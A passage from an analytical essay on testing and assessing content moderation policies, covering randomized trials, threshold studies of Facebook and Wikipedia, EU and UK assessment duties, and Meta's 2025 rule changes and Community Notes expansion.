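A staged launch gives a platform several chances to find a problem before a rule reaches everyone. It works best if the platform randomly chooses who gets the rule first and compares groups over the same weeks. Nextdoor began its first trial in five waves between August and October 2022, with test and control groups in each, so outside events would have affected both groups alike. If a platform launched a rule everywhere at once and compared the month before with the month after, it could mistake the effects of an election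 for those of the rule.

Assigning whole neighborhoods or online groups at random reduces spillover, since people interact mostly within them, but it requires far more users. Suppose a trial covers 200 neighborhoods of 500 people each, and the correlation between neighbors' behavior is only 0.01. The 100,000 people then provide about as much information as 100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.01) ≈ 16,700 people whose behavior is uncorrelated.

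Effects on small communities are even harder to detect. With 100,000 users, the Nextdoor trials could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. A community making up 1% of that sample would have only 1,000 members in the trial, so the smallest effect that could be reliably detected among them would be ten times as large, or 0.2 standard deviations. A platform can enroll more of the community's members, but the size of the community limits how many it can add.

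Even a large trial can miss rare harms. The 50,000 people in the first trial's control group wrote only about 100 offensive posts in a month, so the trial could reliably detect only a change of roughly 50% or more. If none of 10,000 participants suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. On a platform with 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people.

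### Comparing posts on either side of a threshold

A platform can sometimes measure the effects of removal without randomly assigning users. Comments that score just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, but the software acts only on those above it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this fact to study 412 million Facebook comments by adults in the United States. Facebook hid comments that passed the lower of two thresholds on its classifier for violence and incitement. It deleted comments that passed the higher threshold and warned the users who posted them.

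The threshold did not settle every case, because user reports could bring down a comment below it and other systems could spare one above it. The researchers corrected for this with a simple ratio:

effect of a deletion = change in the outcome at the threshold / change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

If the chance of deletion jumps from 10% to 60% and later violations fall by an average of 0.06 per author, each deletion prevents an average of 0.12 violations (0.06 / 0.5).

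The researchers found about the same for people with no recent violations. In the week after a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. They also wrote 4.6 fewer posts and comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the drop in activity was no longer clear, but the drop in violations remained.

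Deletion affected other people as well. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented almost one of the about 1.5 later violations expected on average, mostly by people other than the original author. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anyone's later behavior, which agrees with the Nextdoor trials.

The study defines a violation as a comment that Facebook later hid or deleted, so the apparent improvement partly depends on Facebook's software. Users who learned to reword their threats would appear to behave better. So would speakers of a dialect that the classifier misread, if they stopped using it on Facebook after losing a comment. People from the community would have to read the later comments to tell these cases apart.

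The method also covers only comments near the threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues can't say what would happen if Facebook moved the threshold a long way, and their results don't apply to flagrant threats that score far above it. As in the trials, margins of error are wider for smaller groups. The one-week estimate for people with a recent violation was similar, at 0.11, but its margin of error was more than twice as wide.

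Researchers can run a threshold comparison separately for each group. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, did this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where software flags suspicious edits but volunteers decide whether to undo them. Volunteers tend to be wary of people who edit without an account or have no profile page. The table shows how often volunteers undid edits that the software scored close to the lowest threshold.

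| Editor | Just below the threshold, no flag | Just above the threshold, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Account without a profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Account with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

The flag made volunteers look more closely at edits by people with accounts. Editors without accounts had been 2.9 times as likely as those with accounts to have an edit undone, and the flag reduced this to 1.3 times. But among account holders, it made those without a profile page 2.4 times as likely to have an edit undone as those with one, up from 1.4 times. Someone who compared only editors with and without accounts would have concluded that flagging makes moderation more equal, and missed that it widened the gap among account holders.

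### Consent and stopping rules

Randomized trials of removal raise an ethical problem that threshold comparisons largely avoid. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that exempting some users from moderation leaves up posts that may harm others, and that malicious users could exploit the exemption. An author's consent to the trial doesn't cover the people he insults. A platform can reduce the risk by testing a rule only on borderline posts and continuing to remove clear threats in both groups.

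Secrecy can also do harm. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) describes a study that tested how well AI-written content persuaded Reddit users, without their consent, and was widely condemned. But asking each person for permission would bias a trial if those who trust the platform least refused to take part. A compromise is to announce the trial and let people opt out, but not tell participants which version they have. The platform would also record how many members of each community opt out.

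The platform should decide before the trial which results would make it stop the trial. Suppose it expects 10% of removals to be mistakes. Each week, reviewers who know a community's dialect check 100 of its removed posts, and the platform suspends the rule if they find 18 or more mistakes. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% in any week and 11% over twelve weeks. If the rate has risen to 25%, the platform has about a 96% chance of noticing within a week. The platform has to run this check separately for each community.

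Some harms are too serious for the platform to wait for 18 cases. If the rule takes down a flood warning or locks a crisis helpline out of its account, one confirmed case could be reason enough to suspend the rule while staff find the cause. Someone outside the team that built the rule should have the power to suspend it. The platform should then restore every post the rule wrongly removed, including those whose authors never appealed.

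## Duties to assess a policy in advance, and how they have worked

A platform can launch a policy without these tests unless someone requires them. Laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom now require large platforms to do some assessments, and the voluntary UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend more. The table sets out the main duties. The EU and UK columns follow the laws as adopted in 2022 and 2023 respectively.

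| | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act | UN Guiding Principles (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services on the regulator's register of "Category 1" services, mostly the largest platforms | All companies |
| What | Systemic risks, including harm to free expression and to non-discrimination | Effects of safety measures on users' free expression and privacy | Actual and potential harm to human rights |
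| When | Within four months of notice of designation, then every year, and before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on the risks | When deciding on the measures, and again once they are adopted | At regular intervals, and before major decisions such as a product launch or a policy change |
| What they publish | A report on the results, after an independent audit | The assessment and the steps taken in response | An account of how they deal with the harm |
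| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | None |

### Gaps in the duties

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to examine their moderation systems, their terms and conditions, and how they enforce those terms, including any regional or linguistic differences. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Platforms must also consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, so a platform that removes more posts to reduce hate speech must weigh the loss of legitimate speech. These duties first applied in late August 2023, to platforms including Facebook, TikTok and X.

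The duty to assess a change in advance covers only "functionalities" likely to have a "critical impact", and the law defines neither term. New software that deletes posts automatically would probably qualify. But a platform that rewrites one sentence of its hate speech rule could argue that it has not deployed a functionality, and leave the effects to its next yearly assessment, by which time the new rule might have been in force for months.

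The public sees the assessments even later, because platforms publish them only after the audit. Platforms may also withhold confidential details. The first assessments were due in August 2023, and the companies published them in November 2024.

Since March 2025, the British law has required every service it covers to have "particular regard" to free expression when choosing measures against illegal content. Only Category 1 services must also publish a written assessment, and the regulator, Ofcom, had not published its register of these services by the end of 2025. The assessment concerns safety measures, so a platform that stops removing lawful insults does not have to carry one out. Platforms must reassess the risk of illegal content before any significant change to their service, but many insults that drive people off a platform are legal. The free-expression duty also doesn't require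 a platform to compare effects across communities.

The Guiding Principles come closest to covering unequal effects. Their commentary says that companies should carry out assessments when they change a policy and pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of marginalization. Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with people who may be affected. No regulator enforces the principles, but Meta committed to them in 2021, so critics can hold the company to that.

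### The January 2025 changes

Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before it loosened its rules and cut back automated detection in January 2025, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. The Board responded that April in decisions on individual posts. One of them, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), says that Meta announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and published nothing about any prior human rights review. Meta ordinarily takes significant changes through an internal forum and consults affected groups, and it held six such forums in 2024.

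The Oversight Board asked Meta to assess how its new hateful conduct rules might harm immigrants, particularly refugees and asylum seekers, then reduce those risks and report on its progress every six months. It made similar requests about LGBTQ people and countries outside the West. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, which announced 17 recommendations in all, adds that Meta should check whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries with armed conflicts.

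Meta replied in June 2025, in an update to *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), its page on a case about transgender people. It said it had assessed the risks before January 7, taking into account safeguards such as its other policies and user reports. It promised only to assess whether the Board's recommendation was feasible. The reply contains no findings from the earlier assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta compared any communities or how much it expected abuse to rise.

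User reports are also a weak safeguard against a looser rule. They can alert Meta to a violation that its software no longer scans for, but they can't get an insult removed if the rule now permits it. And a report doesn't guarantee a review. Ten people reported a Polish party's post containing a word for Black people that the Board's majority considers a slur. Meta left the post up, and the Board found that the company had not told these users that their reports were not prioritized for review.

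Meta could have published more in its annual human rights reports. The report on 2024, Meta's *Human rights report*, came out in December 2025 and excludes the January 2025 changes in a footnote because they fell outside the year it covers. The next one, Meta's *Human rights report* (2026), appeared in August 2026, 19 months after the announcement. It lists the changes among Meta's responses to the risk that its moderation limits free expression. Reducing that risk is a benefit, but the Board had asked about the opposite risk, that some groups would suffer more abuse. According to the report, Meta also discussed the impact of the changes with outside groups during 2025, when it was already putting the new rules into effect.

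### Missing error rates

Both human rights reports are based on a list of risks that Meta drew up in 2022, including the risk that some languages and dialects are harder to moderate than others. On this risk, the report on 2024 describes a new system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. This could well reduce mistakes, but the entry gives no error rate for any dialect, before or after the change. The report on 2025 cites speech-recognition models for more than 1,600 languages. Being able to transcribe a language helps in moderating it, but is little evidence of how often the moderation is wrong.

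Meta's language breakdown under the Digital Services Act covers only official EU languages, so a reader can look up how well Facebook's systems perform in Maltese but not in Arabic, which far more people in Europe speak.

Meta can compare languages before a launch when it chooses to. Meta (2023) reported that it ran tests in ten languages "to ensure equitable impact" before changing how it handles wrong removals that have serious consequences.

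Meta may also have more figures than it publishes. In 2022 the Board asked for regular data on the programs that give some users' posts extra review to prevent mistaken removals. It wanted the rates of wrong removals and of violations wrongly left up, and the time taken to reach a decision in each country and language. In an appendix to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta said its systems could now produce key measurements, including some on false positives, but that it was still validating them and had not decided how to share them. The Board had also asked Meta to check for systemic bias in the removals that governments request, and Meta was still considering whether it could do so.

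### Expanding Community Notes outside the United States

In the second case, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice before expanding its version of Community Notes to other countries. It had launched the feature in the United States in 2025, based on X's published algorithm, and wanted to know which countries to leave out. The Board accepted the request in November 2025 and replied in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

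| Condition in a country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta shows that contributors' identities are safe, including under simulated attacks |
| Major election where the integrity of politics is at risk | Do not launch before or during it if Meta finds its safeguards insufficient |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until tests show that the safeguards work |
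| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not launch |
| Languages that Meta cannot properly support | Delay |
| Violence driven by several overlapping divisions | Use extreme caution, and start with countries similar to those where Meta already has data |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |

The Board gives more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. It therefore treats a note that exposes its writer to the police, or spreads hatred of a minority, as more serious than a correction that arrives too late. But corrections are often late or missing. During the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom, five accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts on X, and only one of those posts received a note.

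The warning about overlapping divisions matters most for small communities. Because X's algorithm places all raters on a single scale, the Board fears that two large groups who disagree about most things could agree because they share a prejudice.

Suppose 45 raters support one party, 45 support its rival and 10 belong to a religious minority that both sides dislike. Someone writes a note that repeats a slander about the minority. The 90 party supporters rate it helpful and the other 10 do not. If the algorithm has placed the parties at opposite ends of the scale and the minority in the middle, the note's viewpoint term is zero, because supporters of both parties rate it equally helpful. With the average rating of 0.4 from the earlier example, and ignoring the algorithm's penalties, the note's helpfulness is 0.5, above the 0.40 that X's 2022 version required.

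The partisan note in the earlier example had just as much support but stayed hidden because its opponents were at the other end of the scale. An algorithm that measured several kinds of disagreement could catch the slander too, and experts told the Board that nothing technical prevents Meta from building one. There is little evidence that this problem occurs in practice. A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some examples from India. The Board was unsure how far they generalize but considered the risk plausible enough for Meta to examine.

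### Tests and reporting before the expansion

Meta told the Board that it would test the feature before launching it in a new market, to see how the algorithm works there and whether any language or group of contributors is underrepresented. The Board wants the tests to also cover contributors' anonymity and attempts to rig the ratings, and it urged Meta to publish the results before each launch. This would be a considerable improvement on the American launch. Before that launch, Meta reviewed academic studies of X's system, but it looked only at the United States and mainly at how well notes work. Meta did not indicate that any of this research had dealt with harm to human rights.

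The Board also asked Meta to show it, every six months during the initial expansion, the criteria for choosing countries and evidence of how the company had applied them. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025), updated in June 2026, classes this recommendation as "implementing in part". Meta says it intends to keep the Board informed and that its criteria may include a risk matrix, but it left the content and format of the reports for later discussion.

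Neither document sets a minimum level of participation. The Board says Meta should delay a launch if it can't get enough participation from a country's language groups, but Meta could decide that 2% of contributors is enough for a language spoken by 20% of its users and still say it had followed the advice.

### Who took part in the consultation

The Board received 23 eligible public comments on the expansion. Eight came from the United States and Canada, five each from Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from the Middle East and North Africa, and none from sub-Saharan Africa. North Americans wrote more than a third of the comments, although about 95% of the people who use Meta's services live outside the United States.

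The rules for commenting may have discouraged some people. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, people normally have 14 days to comment, in English or another language the Board accepts for that case, and in at most five pages. A small organization that hears about a consultation late could easily miss the deadline.

Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* takes a more favorable view, calling the process genuinely participatory and pointing out that the Board also held discussions with about 30 people from the Americas, Africa, Asia and Europe. The two legal scholars who wrote it took part in the process, so they saw it up close but are not disinterested. The discussions partly make up for the lack of written comments from sub-Saharan Africa, but most participants were researchers, fact-checkers and advocates,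 who may not know how members of a small language community would use the feature.

Meta's narrow question was a bigger limitation than the number of comments. Meta asked which countries to leave out of the expansion, not whether to expand or whether notes work better than professional fact-checking. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. It had only some confidential summary figures on how notes had performed in the United States, so it relied mostly on research about X, whose users and design differ from Meta's.

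EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations, welcomed the opinion's doubts about relying on notes alone as confirmation that notes are not enough against harmful misinformation. In its April 2025 decisions, the Board had asked Meta to keep comparing notes with professional fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume. By March 2026, Meta reported "significant improvements" in how quickly contributors reached agreement, but gave no figures and no comparison.

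Consulting in advance produced a public list of conditions, which the January 2025 changes lacked. If Meta launches notes in a country at war, anyone can point out that it has ignored the advice. But the advice isn't binding, and the same legal scholars cite reports that Meta has considered ending its funding of the Board by 2028.

### Can assessments become a formality?

A company may decide on a policy first and write the assessment afterwards, and Meta's reports give critics some grounds to suspect this. SMEX, a digital-rights organization based in Lebanon, objected that Meta's report on 2024 covered the war in the Middle East in a single page and presented a disputed rule about the word "Zionist" as though nobody had opposed it. Regular consultation may not help much if the company can ignore the result. Jan Penfrat, a digital-rights advocate quoted in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations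 in oversight work* (2025), argued that effective oversight would need the power to change how Meta's platforms work.

Specific findings are harder to ignore than vague ones. BSR's review of moderation in Israel and Palestine came too late for the people affected in 2021, but it found that Meta lacked a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. Meta could build one, and outsiders could ask whether it had. A statement that the company "took mitigations into account" gives outsiders nothing to follow up. Publishing error rates would also make a perfunctory assessment riskier for the company, because a later audit could show that the rates were wrong.

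### When waiting does more harm than good

People may be in danger while a policy is being assessed. During the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom, Meta designated the country a high-risk location on August 6, after users had published three posts calling for violence against Muslims and immigrants. The Oversight Board later ordered Meta to remove the posts and criticized it for acting too slowly. Requiring a month of tests before Meta could act would have lengthened the delay.

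Whether to wait depends on what a test is likely to find. Suppose a new rule would prevent B units of harm a week and a test takes T weeks. The test has a probability q of revealing a serious fault that would otherwise do L units of harm before anyone corrected it. Testing first is worthwhile if:

q × L > T × B

Suppose the rule would prevent 100 units of harm a week and testing it first would take two weeks. Waiting then allows 200 units of harm. If the test has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would do 50 units of harm a week for a year, or 2,600 in all, it prevents an expected 260 units, so the platform should wait. But if complaints would expose the fault within ten weeks anyway, the test prevents at most 50 expected units, and the platform should launch the rule and test it while it runs.

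This favors assessment most where mistakes are likely to go unnoticed, as in communities whose members rarely appeal. In an emergency, B is much larger, and a platform has good reason to act at once. It can still give the emergency rule an end date and require an assessment before making it permanent. The January 2025 changes were not a response to such an emergency. Every week of delay would have prolonged some wrongful removals, but Meta had tolerated those removals for years.

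### When a powerful group gets a veto

An assessment of unequal effects can also protect the wrong people. If it shows that a rule against falsehoods would affect one party's supporters more, managers who fear that party may drop or weaken the rule.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that Facebook staff who wanted to make the site less divisive had to take their proposals through a review in which Joel Kaplan's policy team had a central role. Facebook had found a larger network of hyperpartisan accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left, so even measures with no political aim, such as reducing clickbait, affected conservative content more. One proposal was to limit the influence of unusually active users. Kaplan's side objected that this could also hurt harmless enthusiasts, and Mark Zuckerberg approved the proposal but cut its strength by 80%. Kaplan's team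 had also received a warning about "conservative partners" when executives rejected most of the "worst of the worst" plan.

Effects on powerful groups matter too. Conservatives can lose legitimate posts, and several members of the Oversight Board warned in the immigration decision that perceived political bias threatens the legitimacy of moderation. But it is better to count mistaken removals than all removals. Suppose automated enforcement of a proposed rule would remove 9,000 posts by supporters of a large party and 1,000 by members of a small community. Reviewers find that 450 of the party supporters' posts and 500 of the community's don't break the rule. Managers who looked only at the totals would try to protect the party, even though 5% of the removals of its supporters' posts are mistakes, compared with half of the community's.

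Who makes the decision also matters. In an earlier opinion, the Board recommended that staff independent of Meta's public policy teams choose which users get extra protection from mistaken removals. Meta has since given regional teams a way to nominate accounts, but it did not say in its latest update that the public policy teams have given up their role. People whose job is to maintain good relations with politicians have a conflict of interest when a rule would anger those politicians, so they can supply evidence but should not make the decision.

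### What an assessment needs in order to change a decision

Managers can act on an assessment only if it reaches them before they commit to a policy and includes an alternative. Before making its January 2025 changes, Meta could have applied two versions of its new rules and thresholds to past posts. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Permitted posts by transgender users no longer removed | Attacks on transgender people left up |
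|---|---|---|
| Version 1: loosen everything | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Version 2: keep the old enforcement for slurs and dehumanizing insults | 900 | 1,500 |

If managers assessed only version 1, they would learn that it helps transgender users in one way and hurts them in another, and they could use that to justify almost any decision. The comparison shows that version 2 keeps 90% of the benefit and leaves up 2,500 fewer attacks. Managers who still preferred version 1 would have to explain why the last 100 posts justified leaving up those attacks. Publishing the figures before the launch would let transgender users dispute them, and repeating the count a few months later would show whether the prediction was right.

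The company also needs a stopping rule, as a trial does. The Board's advice on Community Notes rightly makes a launch depend on evidence, but numerical thresholds would make it much harder to evade. For instance, Meta could commit to delaying a launch if any language used by more than 5% of a country's users had less than half its proportional share of contributors.

Even a good comparison depends on which harms it includes, and the Board's members disagree about that. In the immigration decision, most of them held that Meta should consider how hateful posts accumulate, even if no single post would cause violence. A minority rejected this as too elastic and would remove such posts only if they were likely to incite imminent violence or discrimination. If none of the attacks in the table meets the minority's test, version 1 is better, because it restores 100 more posts and causes no harm that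 counts under that test. If a company decides which harms count only after seeing the figures, it can choose whichever answer supports the policy it already wanted.
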